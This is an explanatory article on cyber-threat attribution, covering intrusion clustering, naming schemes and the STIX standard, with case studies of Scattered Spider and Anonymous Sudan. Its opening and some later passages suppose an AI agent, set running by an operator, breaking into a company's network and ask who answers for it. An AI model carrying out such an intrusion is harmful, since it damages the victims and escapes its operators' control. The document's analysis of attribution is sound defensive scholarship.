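# Attributing harmful incidents involving AI agents and loosely organized misusers

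## How threat analysts group intrusions and name those behind them

In computer security, attribution is the judgement of who or what was behind an incident. Security companies have made such judgements in public since the early 2010s, usually under invented names such as APT29, FIN7 or Scattered Spider. Analysts collect the traces of an intrusion, compare them with traces of others, group the intrusions that look alike and give the group a label. In some cases somebody later links the label to particular people or a government, but in many cases nobody does. People who describe harmful incidents involving AI systems have begun to use the same method, including the naming.

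The routine developed around organized, persistent groups. According to Infosecurity Europe, the security company Mandiant published a paper in 2013 on PLA Unit 61398, a Chinese espionage group, and named the group APT1, the first in a long series of "advanced persistent threats". Such a unit has staff, a budget and standing orders. It works for years, reuses methods that worked before and returns to victims who have removed it from their networks.

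An AI agent is an AI model that takes many steps with tools toward a goal, with little or no human direction between steps. Someone might start one on a rented server, where it runs for an hour, breaks into a company's network, and shuts down. Its way of working comes partly from the model's developer (the organization that built the model) and partly from the harness (the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions), and thousands of strangers may be running the same combination at the same time. The operator, the person or organization that set the agent running and could have stopped it, may have wanted the break-in or known nothing about it. An analyst can collect traces in either case, but it is much less clear that the traces point to the same kind of thing.

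### The Diamond Model

An indicator is a concrete trace that analysts can match across incidents, such as an address, a file, an account or a credential. Tradecraft, which analysts also call "tactics, techniques and procedures", means the habits, tools and procedures seen in an attack. Several security companies organize both using the scheme in *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013), a technical report for the US Department of Defense.

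The basic unit of the scheme is the event, a single step in an intrusion, and every event has four corners. The adversary is whoever acts. The capability is the tool or technique, from guessing passwords by hand to elaborate malware. The infrastructure is whatever carries the attack, such as addresses, domain names, email accounts, or even a USB stick left in a parking lot. The victim is the person, organization or machine under attack. Formally, an event is a list of these features and lesser ones such as time, phase and result, each with its own confidence value. Most entries start out blank, and Caltagirone and colleagues expect the adversary corner to be empty for most events, at least at the time of discovery.

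Threat analysts also distinguish two adversary roles. The adversary operator carries out the intrusion, and the adversary customer stands to benefit from it. The two may be the same person, or a customer may direct several operators who have never met.

Analysts fill in blank corners of the diamond by pivoting, which means using one piece of evidence to find the next. In the report's example, a company finds malware on its network containing the domain name of the server that controls it. The domain leads to a numerical address, and the company's firewall logs show other machines inside the network that contacted the same address. The registration record for the address may give details of its owner. Five lines connect the four corners of the basic diamond, but none directly joins the victim and the adversary, so an analyst reaches the adversary through the tools or the servers. An extended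 version links the two by motive, meaning what the adversary needs and the victim can supply.

Caltagirone and colleagues call the events within one intrusion an activity thread. These events are linked by cause and effect, as when a phishing email leads to an infection, which leads to a theft. An activity group consists of events from different intrusions, linked only by resemblance. Most threat analysts now use "activity cluster" for incidents they group because the evidence overlaps, without yet claiming who is behind them.

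Building such a set takes six steps. The analyst states the problem, chooses and weights the relevant features, creates the groups, sorts new events into them as they arrive, analyzes the result, and redefines the groups when errors surface. People in a hurry tend to skip the first step, but it matters because features that reveal a common adversary will often fail to reveal a common malware author. The same events can therefore properly yield different clusters for different questions. Searching for every incident that involved a certain AI model, for example, should produce different groups than searching for every incident run by a certain person.

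### Four invented incidents

Suppose an analyst keeps an archive of 1,000 incidents, four of them new. All four began with a phishing email. Incidents 1 and 2 involved the same custom loader, a small program that fetches the rest of the malware. Nobody has seen this loader anywhere else. Incidents 2 and 3 involved control servers with the same unusual configuration. Incidents 3 and 4 involved the same remote-control tool, which anyone can download for free.

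| Trait | Incident 1 | Incident 2 | Incident 3 | Incident 4 | Incidents in archive with the trait | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | yes | yes | yes | yes | 900 | 0.1 |
| Custom loader | yes | yes | no | no | 2 | 6.2 |
| Peculiar server configuration | no | yes | yes | no | 2 | 6.2 |
| Public remote-control tool | no | no | yes | yes | 400 | 0.9 |

Incidents 1 and 2 share two traits, as do 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. Every other pair shares only the phishing email. Under the rule that two shared traits make a link, the four incidents form a chain, so the analyst groups them into a single cluster.

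The last column is meant to prevent this. It follows an idea that Berninger (2019) described in *Going ATOMIC* for the security company FireEye, which was then tracking 50 named groups and thousands of unnamed clusters. The fewer cases that have a trait, the higher its weight. In the simplest form, the weight is the natural logarithm of the total number of cases divided by the number with the trait. For the loader that is ln(1,000/2), or 6.2, and for phishing it is ln(1,000/900), or 0.1. Adding the weights of the shared traits gives 6.3 for incidents 1 and 2, 6.3 for incidents 2 and 3, and 1.0 for incidents 3 and 4. On this evidence, incidents 1, 2 and 3 belong together, and incident 4 should stay outside the group.

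Incidents 1 and 3 have almost nothing in common directly, and only incident 2 connects them. If responders to incident 2 mistook two intruders in the same network that week for one, there would be little reason to group incidents 1 and 3. Such a mistake is plausible because, as Caltagirone and colleagues note, one victim can host several adversaries at once.

Berninger's real system also multiplies each weight by how often the group used the trait, and it treats malware, infrastructure, methods and so on as separate topics. Within each topic, it compares two groups' lists of weights using cosine similarity, which here runs from 0 for nothing shared to 1 for identical proportions. To determine how much each topic should count, FireEye's data scientists split well-known groups into thousands of artificial fragments, labeled which fragments came from the same group, and trained the model to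 find the topic weights that best reproduced those groupings. After its deployment in December 2018, the system helped analysts discover or justify dozens of merges.

The training answers came from groupings that FireEye's analysts had already made, so a good score shows that the model agrees with the analysts, not that the groups correspond to real organizations. Cosine similarity can also mislead. If the table is treated as a single topic, the similarities for the three linked pairs are 0.71, 0.70 and 0.15, which are reasonable. But a fifth incident, known only to have involved phishing and the same free tool, would have a similarity of exactly 1 to incident 4, even though hundreds of other incidents would supply the same evidence. Berninger counts indifference to size as a strength because it lets a small new cluster match a large, well-documented group. However, it also means that two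 clusters with only a few common features can look identical. An analyst needs some minimum of rare evidence for the similarity to be meaningful.

Suppose the analyst merges incident 4 into the cluster after all. The cluster's description now includes the address of that incident's control server. Next month a sixth incident comes from the same address and so matches the description too, although the address belongs to a cheap hosting company with thousands of customers. Caltagirone and colleagues call the original mistake overfitting and give a shared public tool and shared hosting space as typical causes. They warn that it compounds, since each wrongly included incident makes further wrong matches more likely. Splitting the cluster fixes the error, but someone first has to notice evidence that does not fit. How far a match on a shared tool should shift an analyst's belief depends on how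 many other people use it. When the tool is the only thing anyone can identify, the attribution depends entirely on that number.

### Provisional names and promotion

Because early clusters are so often wrong, security companies give them plain names at first. In the best-known system, described in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2022* (2022), analysts who cannot connect new activity to a known group open an "uncategorized" cluster with a number, such as UNC2452. Each cluster begins with an anchor, a defining trait that usually comes from a single incident. A typical anchor is a malware sample that connects to a domain the intruder controls. The cluster grows as more evidence arrives. It may merge into an existing group or, after long research, graduate to its own name, which is APT plus a number for groups that mostly spy and FIN plus a number for groups that are after money. Berninger adds that graduation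 required understanding how the group worked in each phase of an attack and linking it to a state-aligned program or a criminal operation.

In December 2020, FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* reported a campaign, labeled UNC2452, in which intruders had tampered with updates of a widely used network-management product. The company did not merge that cluster with APT29 until May 2022, 17 months later. In *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution*, Collier and Ronis (2023) defend this approach because defenders got usable details within days while the analysts took their time. They also acknowledge that if the bar for merging is too high, the people who need to act on a threat can't see its full extent.

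Analysts can require strong evidence before merging two clusters. Mandiant kept UNC2891 and UNC1945 apart even though both involved the same toolkit of more than a hundred commands, the same unusual program for unpacking it, the same backdoor and similar storage directories. Under the weighting in the table above, they would score as nearly identical. Mandiant separated them mainly because it perceived a difference in motive, since one cluster went mostly after financial organizations in the Asia-Pacific region and the other after telecom companies and managed service providers. That seems reasonable, because two crews could have got their tools from one supplier, but it means the deciding evidence was a guess about purpose.

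Even a promoted name can cover only part of an intrusion. Mandiant applies the name FIN12 to a prolific ransomware group's activity after a break-in, because analysts had high confidence that other criminals supplied the access. A report that "FIN12 attacked a hospital" therefore does not mean that one gang carried out the whole intrusion.

In July 2026 Google, which owns Mandiant, began replacing the APT and FIN names with two-word names, under a scheme described in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026). FIN7 became WILD COMET and APT41 became SPIRE CASTLE. The second word shows a group's origin or type, with CASTLE for China and COMET for criminals. Google still uses UNC numbers for early-stage clusters, and Microsoft similarly labels such clusters "Storm" followed by a four-digit number. Recorded Future's *Threat Actor and Malware Taxonomy*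 requires analysts to fill at least two corners of the diamond before they open a temporary group.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the most explicit set of rules for promoting a grouping from one level to the next in July 2025. The activity cluster is the lowest level. It has a name like CL-STA-0001, where the middle letters mark a suspected motive (state, crime, mixed or unknown). Two related events are usually enough to form a cluster, provided the analyst records why they seem linked beyond coincidence. In Unit 42's example, a single malicious file links a phishing email at one bank, an infection at another, and a blog post. That link is weaker evidence if the file is common.

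A cluster can become a temporary threat group, with the prefix TGR, when analysts are confident that one actor is behind it. To judge this, they examine exact commands and configurations, not just general techniques, and look for evidence against a single actor, such as a sudden change of targets. They normally observe the activity for at least six months to avoid grouping unrelated opportunists together, though unusually rich evidence from one major incident can shorten this period. A permanent name requires several items of evidence for each of the four corners, from multiple reliable sources, and the agreement of a review board.

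*Threat Attribution Framework* (Hilt) describes a similar approach at TrendAI, a business unit of Trend Micro. Provisional names such as SHADOW-EARTH-007 combine an element for the motive (earth for espionage, water for money, fire for destruction, wind for hacktivism) with a running number. Analysts must also build the strongest rival explanation and try to refute it, and they can't raise their confidence if the evidence doesn't rule it out. For incident 4, the rival explanation is that somebody else downloaded the same free tool. The evidence can't rule that out, so confidence would not rise.

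Unit 42 and TrendAI both grade evidence with an adapted version of the Admiralty System, in which a letter from A to F rates the source and a digit from 1 to 6 rates the information. An A2 item, which is probably true and comes from a fully reliable source, counts for far more than a D4. The companies apply the scale differently. Unit 42 starts its own sensor data at A and an IP address at 4, because one address can serve many unrelated customers. Its analysts may raise the score if, for example, the address appears in the malware's settings. TrendAI gives any IP address a D4, a custom loader an A2 and a forum handle reused across sites a B2, and its analysts may not adjust these scores. The same address in the same log could therefore start as an A4 at Unit 42 and a D4 at TrendAI. The grades keep colleagues consistent with each other, but neither company publishes how often its clusters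 turned out to be wrong.

Analysts also grade links between a cluster and a group. Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution* uses "confirmed" for full confidence, "suspected" for high or moderate confidence, and "possible association" for low confidence. Collier and Ronis caution that confidence is different from specificity. An analyst may be quite sure that a Russian state sponsor was behind an operation but much less sure which Russian group it was.

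### Clusters and actors in the STIX standard

A set of similar incidents and the people behind them are easy to confuse once both have names. STIX, a data format that security organizations use to exchange threat information, has separate records for the two. *What is STIX?* defines an intrusion set as a grouped set of behaviors and resources with common properties, "believed to be orchestrated by a single organization". OASIS Open's *STIX v2.1* (2025), the current specification, defines threat actors as real people, groups and organizations whom analysts believe to be acting with "malicious intent", and states that a threat actor is not an intrusion set.

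ServiceNow's *Intrusion Set* (2025), a guide for users of that company's software, explains that analysts can assign new activity to an intrusion set while the people behind it remain unknown, and that people can leave one set for another or work for several. The links between records show how far an analyst has got with attribution. One link attributes an intrusion set to a threat actor, and a second attributes the threat actor to an identity, as in OASIS Open's example of a hacker known as jay-sm17h whose real identity is John Smith. An analyst may make only the first link, or neither.

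The threat actor record has fields for goals, sophistication, resources and several kinds of motivation, but almost all of them are optional, so a record with a name and little else is valid. This allows reification, the mistake of treating an analysts' grouping as if it were a real organization with members, aims and a history. MITRE ATT&CK, another widely used reference, makes no such separation. Its "groups" are clusters that the security community tracks under a common name, whatever analysts call them, and different companies' definitions may overlap only in part. Collier and Ronis describe how the label "Winnti" lost much of its meaning as different organizations attached it to different things by inconsistent methods.

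STIX lets an analyst dispute somebody else's record by attaching an opinion marked "strongly disagree". In the specification's invented example, an analyst rejects a new attribution to PandaCat, a group that had attacked Spanish infrastructure for three years, because the change of target is too great. STIX has separate records for tools and malware. Under its definitions, an AI agent would have to be recorded as one of these, and the actor would have to be a person or an organization behind it.

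### Levels of attribution and what each is for

How much attribution someone needs depends on what they plan to do with it. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) described attribution as reducing uncertainty on a tactical, an operational and a strategic level. They argued against the usual view that it is a technical problem which forensic evidence either solves or fails to solve. Tactical work is mostly about how the intruders did it. Operational work is about what kind of operation it was and what kind of attacker would mount it. Strategic work is about who is responsible, why they did it and how to respond. Rid and Buchanan wrote that attribution "is what states make of it", and the quality of an answer depends partly on how much time and skill a government is willing to devote to it.

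Collier and Ronis give the same terms slightly more practical meanings. For them, tactical attribution means linking indicators into clusters, operational attribution means profiling a cluster's capabilities and motives, and strategic attribution means identifying a named person or only a sponsor. The later stages depend on the clusters, but many people can stop after the first. A small company that wants to block an intruder needs the addresses and files. A company with its own threat-hunting team can use a profile to look for the next attack before it comes. Governments need the identity to impose sanctions or take other political action.

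For incidents that involve software agents, dividing attribution by what is identified is more useful than Rid and Buchanan's division by kind of work. An analyst may identify the machine or account from which the harm came, the person operating it, or the party answerable for it. Defenders mostly need the machine or account, because they can block an address or cancel a credential without knowing whose it is. Prosecutors need the operator, because a court cannot try a cluster of intrusions. Diplomats need the answerable party, which is often a government whose officials did not carry out the intrusion themselves, and knowing who is answerable does not settle whether to say so publicly. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, observes that a good deal of significant activity has been attributed, contrary to the conventional wisdom, and considers when a state should make an attribution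 public.

Identifying the people behind intrusions can also help with defence. Caltagirone and colleagues describe "Berferd", a group of hackers who kept coming back despite technical countermeasures and attempts at public shaming, until a phone call to their mothers stopped them.

The last level is harder with an AI agent, and more forensic work cannot fix that. A full log might establish which account ran the agent and who owned the account. It cannot settle whether the owner, the developer of the model or the maker of the harness should answer for what the agent did, because that depends on the duties each of them had.

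### What the method takes for granted

Analysts who group and name intrusions this way rely on some assumptions that were mostly sound for spy units and established criminal gangs. One is that the actor will continue to operate. Caltagirone and colleagues' seventh axiom says this only of a subset of adversaries, those with the motive and resources to keep going against resistance, and they accept that many intruders take what they can and leave. Their scheme can also record a one-off event. But they say they built it to address whether the adversary will return, and analysts who name an adversary expect that it will. Unit 42's six months of observation rest on the same expectation. An agent that ran for an hour will not be there in six months, though the person who ran it might be.

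Analysts also look for stable habits, though the evidence that habits distinguish groups is weaker than the analysts' confidence suggests. Intruders can easily change indicators, so analysts have long hoped that behavior would identify them more reliably. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (2025) tested this on two knowledge bases that list the known behavior of threat groups. When the researchers combined the two sources, fewer than 30% of groups had any behavior specific to them. After the researchers added exploited vulnerabilities and further techniques from threat reports, 64% of groups still had none. These lists describe behavior coarsely, and groups may differ more in the exact commands and settings that Unit 42's analysts examine, but outsiders mostly have only the lists. With AI agents, a habit may come from the model or the harness, in which case it will be stable but shared by everyone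 who uses that model or harness.

A custom loader is rated A2 because building one takes effort, so its makers will probably keep using it and strangers probably won't have it. An internet address is rated D4 because anyone can rent one quickly. The rare traits that account for nearly all the weight in the table are rare because they took a lot of effort to produce. If a model can write a new loader for each victim, matches between one operator's attacks will disappear.

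The last factor is intent. The first axiom of the Diamond Model says that every intrusion event has an adversary "taking a step towards an intended goal", and the STIX definition of a threat actor also includes intent. Analysts kept UNC2891 and UNC1945 separate because of intent. Naming can depend on it too. Unit 42 must know a group's motive before promoting it to a named group, and TrendAI uses its label for an unknown motive only in provisional names. If nobody ordered an intrusion, an analyst would have tools, servers and a victim, but nothing certain to enter in the diamond's adversary corner. Caltagirone and colleagues treat an empty corner as a gap in knowledge and a reason to keep investigating.

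## Scattered Spider, one name for a loose community

Since 2022, security companies, police and reporters have used the name Scattered Spider for a long series of computer break-ins at phone carriers, casinos, retailers and a transport network. The intruders are mostly young English speakers in the United States and Britain. Many come from the Com, a community spread across online chats and forums, whose members learn the same tricks, tools and phone scripts from one another. The intruders were people, but they posed a problem for analysts that also arises with AI agents, because many separate parties worked in nearly the same way without belonging to a common organization.

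### What each company's label covers

According to Group-IB, its competitor CrowdStrike coined the name for whoever was behind a campaign that began in June 2022. The intruders targeted phone carriers and outsourcing firms to carry out SIM swaps, in which a thief gets a carrier to move a victim's number to a phone the thief controls. Other security companies tracking similar break-ins gave them their own names. Mandiant's *Defending Against UNC3944* (2025) says only that its cluster "overlaps with public reporting on Scattered Spider". In a 2024 version of its public list, Microsoft gave three other companies' labels as synonyms for its own, without qualification.

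| Label | Company | What the label covers, by the company's own account |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered Spider | CrowdStrike | The adversary behind the SIM-swapping campaign of June 2022, and later activity |
| 0ktapus | Group-IB | One team among several within Scattered Spider |
| UNC3944 | Mandiant | A cluster that overlaps with what others call Scattered Spider |
| Octo Tempest | Microsoft | The same thing as 0ktapus, Scattered Spider and UNC3944 |
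| Muddled Libra | Unit 42 | In one account a subset of Scattered Spider, in others the same thing |

These definitions can't all be right. If 0ktapus is one team within Scattered Spider, the two names are not synonyms, and Octo Tempest can't be a synonym for both. Yet the FBI's *Scattered Spider* (2023), a government advisory updated in 2025, equates Scattered Spider with six other names, including Oktapus, UNC3944 and Muddled Libra. Anyone who combines that list with press reports that Scattered Spider attacked the British retailer Marks & Spencer will conclude that 0ktapus did it. But Group-IB, which coined the name 0ktapus, considers it highly probable that the people behind the two campaigns have no direct connection.

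Unit 42's own reports are inconsistent about whether Muddled Libra is a single group. *Muddled Libra's Strike Teams* calls the idea of a traditional, monolithic group "disingenuous" and describes a loose collaboration of personas who meet in chat apps. Unit 42 had counted at least seven teams since late 2022, but said the distinction meant little because people moved between them. Yet *A Peek Into Muddled Libra's Operational Playbook* attributes a September 2025 intrusion, with high confidence, to "the cybercrime group Muddled Libra (aka Scattered Spider, UNC3944)". That confidence applies to the category rather than to any particular team, a distinction the second report doesn't mention.

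In June 2026, Group-IB argued most fully that Scattered Spider is not a single group. The teams it had observed were not much larger than five people. Some talked about "Scattered Spider" in the third person, and some may not have known that the others existed. They shared a language, similar targets and several Telegram chats. Their phone scripts were also similar, which Group-IB attributes to common teachers rather than common membership. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Scattered Spider's Structure More Like a Cybercrime Collective* that Group-IB compared Scattered Spider to Anonymous, the hacktivist movement in which separate circles use one identity without necessarily coordinating.

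Group-IB's evidence comes largely from its own monitoring, so outsiders cannot check how it separated one team from the next. A five-person team with a second chat that Group-IB never saw would look smaller and more isolated than it was. But other companies' descriptions fit its account reasonably well. According to Group-IB, the intelligence company Intel 471 uses Scattered Spider as a "catch-all term" for patterns in intrusions that different people may have carried out, and the French company Sekoia treats it as an umbrella over several intrusion sets. The specialists mostly agree that there is no single gang, though they still write as if there were one.

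### From the casinos to the courts

In September 2023, intruders hit the casino companies Caesars and MGM Resorts. The MGM attack disrupted parts of Las Vegas for days and cost the company an estimated $100 million (Martin, 2026, *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme*). Mandiant reports that the people in its cluster had by then moved from SIM swaps to ransomware and extortion with stolen data. They also worked with outside ransomware suppliers. Group-IB links the casino attacks to a supplier called BlackCat, and the 2025 attacks on Marks & Spencer and the food retailer Co-op to another called DragonForce.

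In July 2025, British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over the attacks on Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods. Brian Krebs (2025), in *UK Arrests Four in 'Scattered Spider' Ransom Group*, wrote that the breaches had been linked to the "loosely-affiliated" group. His unnamed sources told him that one of the four had allegedly taken part in the MGM attack too. If they are right, at least one person links the casino and retail attacks. That would be much better evidence of continuity than a similar phone script, but it wouldn't show whether anyone else took part in both. SC Media's summary of Mandiant's advice that year was more cautious about the retail attacks, describing actors with tactics "similar to UNC3944".

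Later in 2025, offenders began using a new name that they chose themselves, "Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters". It combines Scattered Spider with ShinyHunters and LAPSUS$, two other names known for data theft and extortion. In ITPro's *Scattered Spider evolved massively in 2025*, Ed Williams of the security company Trustwave describes the new name as an umbrella identity that lets several operators "present a unified front when advantageous". CrowdStrike's analysts invented the name Scattered Spider, so people in the community had adopted a label that outsiders gave them.

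Soon afterwards, a letter on the BreachForums website said that Scattered Spider and several allied groups were going dark and that any new Telegram accounts in their name would be impostors. Arete's *Scattered Spider Claims to be Going Dark* (2025) reports that researchers found signs that some of these groups were still active, possibly turning toward financial and technology companies. By November the collective was claiming more than 200 corporate victims through a single software supplier, according to Vali Cyber, a security vendor. It is hard to say what the letter could have ended, because no leader could disband a set of teams that had learned the same methods in the same chats, and nobody could verify that the letter's writers spoke for the rest.

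Courts, meanwhile, dealt with individuals and specific crimes. Noah Urban received ten years in a US prison in 2025. Thalha Jubair and Owen Flowers pleaded guilty in London in June 2026 to conspiring against the computer systems of Transport for London, which runs the city's public transport. Krebs (2026) reports in *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* that American prosecutors accuse Jubair and others of 120 intrusions between May 2022 and September 2025, with at least $115 million in ransom payments. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Teenage TfL hackers sentenced to years in prison following Scattered Spider attacks* that Jubair and Flowers received prison sentences in July 2026. In November a US judge sentenced Tyler Buchanan, a Scot, to six years.

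Group-IB says that arresting some teams will not stop the threat, and attacks did continue after each round of arrests. But Vali Cyber reports that Mandiant saw a lull in intrusions it could attribute directly to UNC3944 after the arrests of mid-2025. Both observations can be true because Mandiant's cluster is narrower than the popular name, so it could go quiet while other teams carried on. Anyone who wants to measure the effect of an arrest therefore has to define the group beforehand, or the result will depend on which company's definition is used.

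### What the shared name is good for

A single familiar name helps defenders coordinate. FS-ISAC's *Cross-Sector Mitigations* (2025) is a guide by ten American organizations to defending against Scattered Spider. Each organization helps companies in its industry share security information, and the industries include banking, healthcare, airlines, car manufacturing and food production. A hospital can use the guide to learn from an attack on a casino. The FBI advisory also collects methods such as posing as a company's help desk to obtain an employee's login under one name. This advice is useful even if Scattered Spider isn't a single gang, because a help desk that properly checks callers' identities is protected against all seven teams.

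The name also lets someone investigating a new break-in look up several years of reports, some of which may involve the same suspects. Police can use it to tell the public what sort of crime an arrest relates to, and reporters can use it to follow a story from one victim to the next. A description such as "a loose set of English-speaking intruders who impersonate IT staff" would be more accurate but much less useful for most of these purposes.

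Forrester's *Decoding The Naming Game* is more critical of labels, arguing that nicknames add drama, heroes and villains to tedious work but do little to help security teams work out how a threat affects their own defences. That seems right about the nickname itself. The benefit comes from many organizations using the same name, and a dull one would work as well if people remembered it.

### How a grouping turns into a gang

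The coverage of Buchanan is a clear example of reification. Martin notes that Buchanan had previously been the "suspected ringleader" of the collective. Spanish police arrested him in June 2024, and the attack on Transport for London followed in August. He may well have led a team, but he could only have been the ringleader of all of Scattered Spider if it were a single organized group, which Group-IB and Unit 42 say it is not.

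Martin also lists the MGM ransomware attack among the charges against Buchanan. The US Department of Justice's *British National Sentenced to 6 Years in Federal Prison* (2026) describes a conspiracy to break into at least a dozen companies through text-message phishing and to steal more than $11.6 million in virtual currency from individuals. The phishing Buchanan admitted to took place in the summer of 2022, a year before the casino attacks, according to Krebs's running file, *Scattered Spider*. It would be natural to attribute both crimes to a member if Scattered Spider were one gang, but if it is a style of crime, each person's part in each intrusion needs its own evidence.

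An attribution to Scattered Spider can also become evidence for later ones. Arete's *Scattered Spider Adapts to Evolving Threat Landscaped* relays an analysis that identified a partner of RansomHub, a ransomware service that emerged in 2024, as a present or former member of Scattered Spider. The analysis based this on the person's use of the same tools, tactics and techniques as an earlier Scattered Spider intruder. The tools included ngrok and Remmina, which are ordinary products that anyone can obtain. If analysts accept the identification, they have one more precedent for linking the next intruder who uses those tools to Scattered Spider.

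Suppose ten teams of five people learned the same script in the same chat and are equally active. If a new break-in matches the script, each team has a one-in-ten chance of being responsible. An analyst who has filed all ten teams under one name sees a perfect match every time. After 50 incidents, the profile for that name will be detailed and consistent but contain almost no information about which people were involved.

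Group-IB also relies on resemblance to decide which teams belong to Scattered Spider. It included some teams that targeted bank employees because their web addresses followed a "Scattered Spider-like" pattern and they shared some aims with the others, although it did not know what they planned to do after getting in. This is legitimate because Group-IB defines Scattered Spider as a movement with common techniques, and anyone who uses those techniques qualifies. But a reader would be mistaken to infer from this grouping that the teams have members in common.

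Offenders also get publicity from the labels. Krebs's sources said that one of the people arrested in July 2025 had given anonymous media interviews as a member of the group. Group-IB ranked Scattered Spider first in its "Top 10 Masked Actors" for 2026, which counts notoriety among its criteria, and credited it with "social engineering mastery". The entry does call it a decentralized community, but a teenager in the Com could still cite the ranking to frighten a victim into paying. Such publicity could plausibly bring in recruits or raise ransoms, but neither effect has been measured.

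Anyone can also use a famous name, because there is no membership test. A stranger who signs an extortion note "Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters" gains the reputation of three groups. Even the farewell letter warned of impostors, and Arete notes that the Telegram channels the letter described as genuine were of doubtful legitimacy from the start. Analysts who treat the name in a note as evidence of who wrote it will attribute impostors' crimes to the people they imitate.

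### How much do companies' evidence overlap?

Analysts could tolerate rival names if the companies were looking at the same evidence. In *A different cup of TI?*, Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) tested whether two leading sellers of threat intelligence were doing so. Researchers normally can't get access to these subscriptions, and high-end feeds cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. One of the researchers therefore interned at an organization that subscribed to both and analyzed the data on its premises, on condition that the sellers stayed anonymous.

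The researchers examined 7,308 reports and 420,173 indicators from 2013 to 2018. They matched the companies' actor names using a public list of aliases kept by the security researcher Florian Roth, which let them assign about 30% of the indicators to a common actor. That left 22 actors that both companies claimed to track. For each actor, they calculated the share of the two companies' combined indicators that appeared in both feeds. They treated an indicator as valid for 360 days, instead of the 30 used in earlier work, so that they would, if anything, overestimate the overlap.

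On average, the two feeds shared 2.8% of the internet addresses, 4.0% of the domain names and 2.5% of the file fingerprints that either company tied to an actor. The highest overlap for any actor was 21%, for internet addresses. When an indicator appeared in both feeds, the second company listed it on average more than a month after the first, though that average comes from only a few dozen cases.

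Bouwman and colleagues see this mainly as a problem of coverage, because each company sees only a small part of what an actor does. Another possible explanation is that the alias list paired names that do not belong together, so the companies shared few indicators because they were following different people. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, and under either one, a customer who assumes that two reports under matching names corroborate each other may be wrong. The data are also old and do not directly cover Scattered Spider, but small teams that put up a phishing page for only a few minutes should be even harder for two companies to observe.

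Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador (2025), in *Hesperus is Phosphorus*, give good reason to doubt alias lists. They took 3,287 actor names from 15 public sources, connected two names whenever a published list called them aliases, and treated each connected set as one supposed actor. This produced 977 sets. About 62% contained a single name and 90% contained four or fewer, so most actors have no alias problem. The problem is concentrated among famous actors. The number of aliases correlated strongly with the number of reports about an actor (0.92) and the number of companies reporting on it (0.88). Scattered Spider, which has seven names in the FBI advisory alone, belongs to the minority with many aliases.

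The biggest set contained 514 names, largely because of single bad links. A set of n connected names implies n(n − 1)/2 pairs of aliases, so this one implies 131,841 pairs. Only one link, between an operation called Dark Seoul and a group called Bronze Edison, joined 114 of the names to the other 400. Without it, the two parts imply 6,441 and 79,800 pairs, 35% fewer in total. The chain of four invented incidents failed in the same way.

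Roa and colleagues traced some of these links to their origins. US officials had used "Grizzly Steppe" for an operation by two separate Russian groups. One list recorded the name as an alias of each group, which made the groups aliases of each other. Another list merged two different operations that were both called Daybreak, even though the encyclopedia that described them included an explicit warning that they were not the same. The researchers add that public information is usually not enough to tell whether a given link is true, so a better algorithm would not solve the problem.

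### Anonymous Sudan

Analysts can also go wrong by assuming a group's name is false. In early 2023, a group calling itself Anonymous Sudan began knocking websites offline by flooding them with traffic. It said its members were Sudanese activists, but many analysts suspected it was a Russian front. The group posted in Russian as well as Arabic and English, allied itself with the pro-Russian hacking group Killnet, and chose several targets that suited Russian interests. In October 2024, US prosecutors charged two Sudanese brothers with running it.

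The charges do not prove guilt or rule out Russian encouragement. But the clues were always consistent with a more ordinary explanation, that Sudanese hackers used Russian to appeal to Killnet's large audience because they could benefit from its attention. Allies and language are easy to choose, so they are weak evidence of who is behind an attack. Readers of analysts' reports mistook Scattered Spider's many small teams for one organization, whereas analysts themselves saw a state behind Anonymous Sudan, which prosecutors say was a family operation.

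### Translating, replacing and retiring names

In June 2025 Microsoft and CrowdStrike began publishing a table that matches their labels. CrowdStrike said that analysts from the two companies had already compared evidence and resolved the naming of more than 80 actors, and it planned a working group to keep the table current. Microsoft stressed that it wanted a way to translate between existing naming standards, not a single standard. Mandiant and Unit 42 told CyberScoop that they were taking part, and CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers hoped the effort would grow into an independent, authoritative guide. Sophos, another security company, said it was unclear which other vendors would be included.

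Direct comparison between analysts improves on copying aliases from blog posts. However, a translation table works best when two companies have drawn the same boundary around a group and differ only in the name they use. For Scattered Spider they have drawn different boundaries, so a useful entry would need to specify "contains", "overlaps with" or "shares some members with", and that relation could change whenever someone switched teams.

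The table did not stop companies from creating new names either. In July 2026, Google replaced its APT and FIN numbers with what the subtitle of CyberScoop's *Google's solution to hacker name confusion?* called "yet another naming system". Google Threat Intelligence Group conceded that different companies' actors can rarely be compared directly, because no two organizations see the same activity. Its published selection of new names included several UNC clusters but not UNC3944, even though more than four years had passed since the campaign that made Scattered Spider known.

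Some critics want plainer names that don't flatter attackers. Microsoft's weather-themed scheme of 2023 drew complaints that names like Strawberry Tempest and Pistachio Tempest sounded like ice cream flavours. MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information, has proposed common rules for naming actors, partly to keep their names distinct from those of their tools and operations. Roa and colleagues think agreement on such rules is plausible but adoption much less so, since companies would have to share private and sensitive evidence to establish that they mean the same actor. Neutral names can also fail to catch on. The press preferred Scattered Spider to UNC3944, and Google gave up its numbered names partly because they made tracking "an exercise in memorization".

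Names could also expire. Vidal, an analyst at SecAlliance, argued in a conference talk that labels lose relevance as operators retire, move or go to prison, as new information undermines old judgements, and as the companies that maintained a label close their research teams. He used APT28 and APT17 as examples of groups with differing degrees of continuity and proposed checks on whether old reports still apply. But Roa and colleagues found that a discarded provisional name is often the only link between an early report and later ones, so an expired label would have to remain searchable, preferably with the dates when analysts began and stopped vouching for it.

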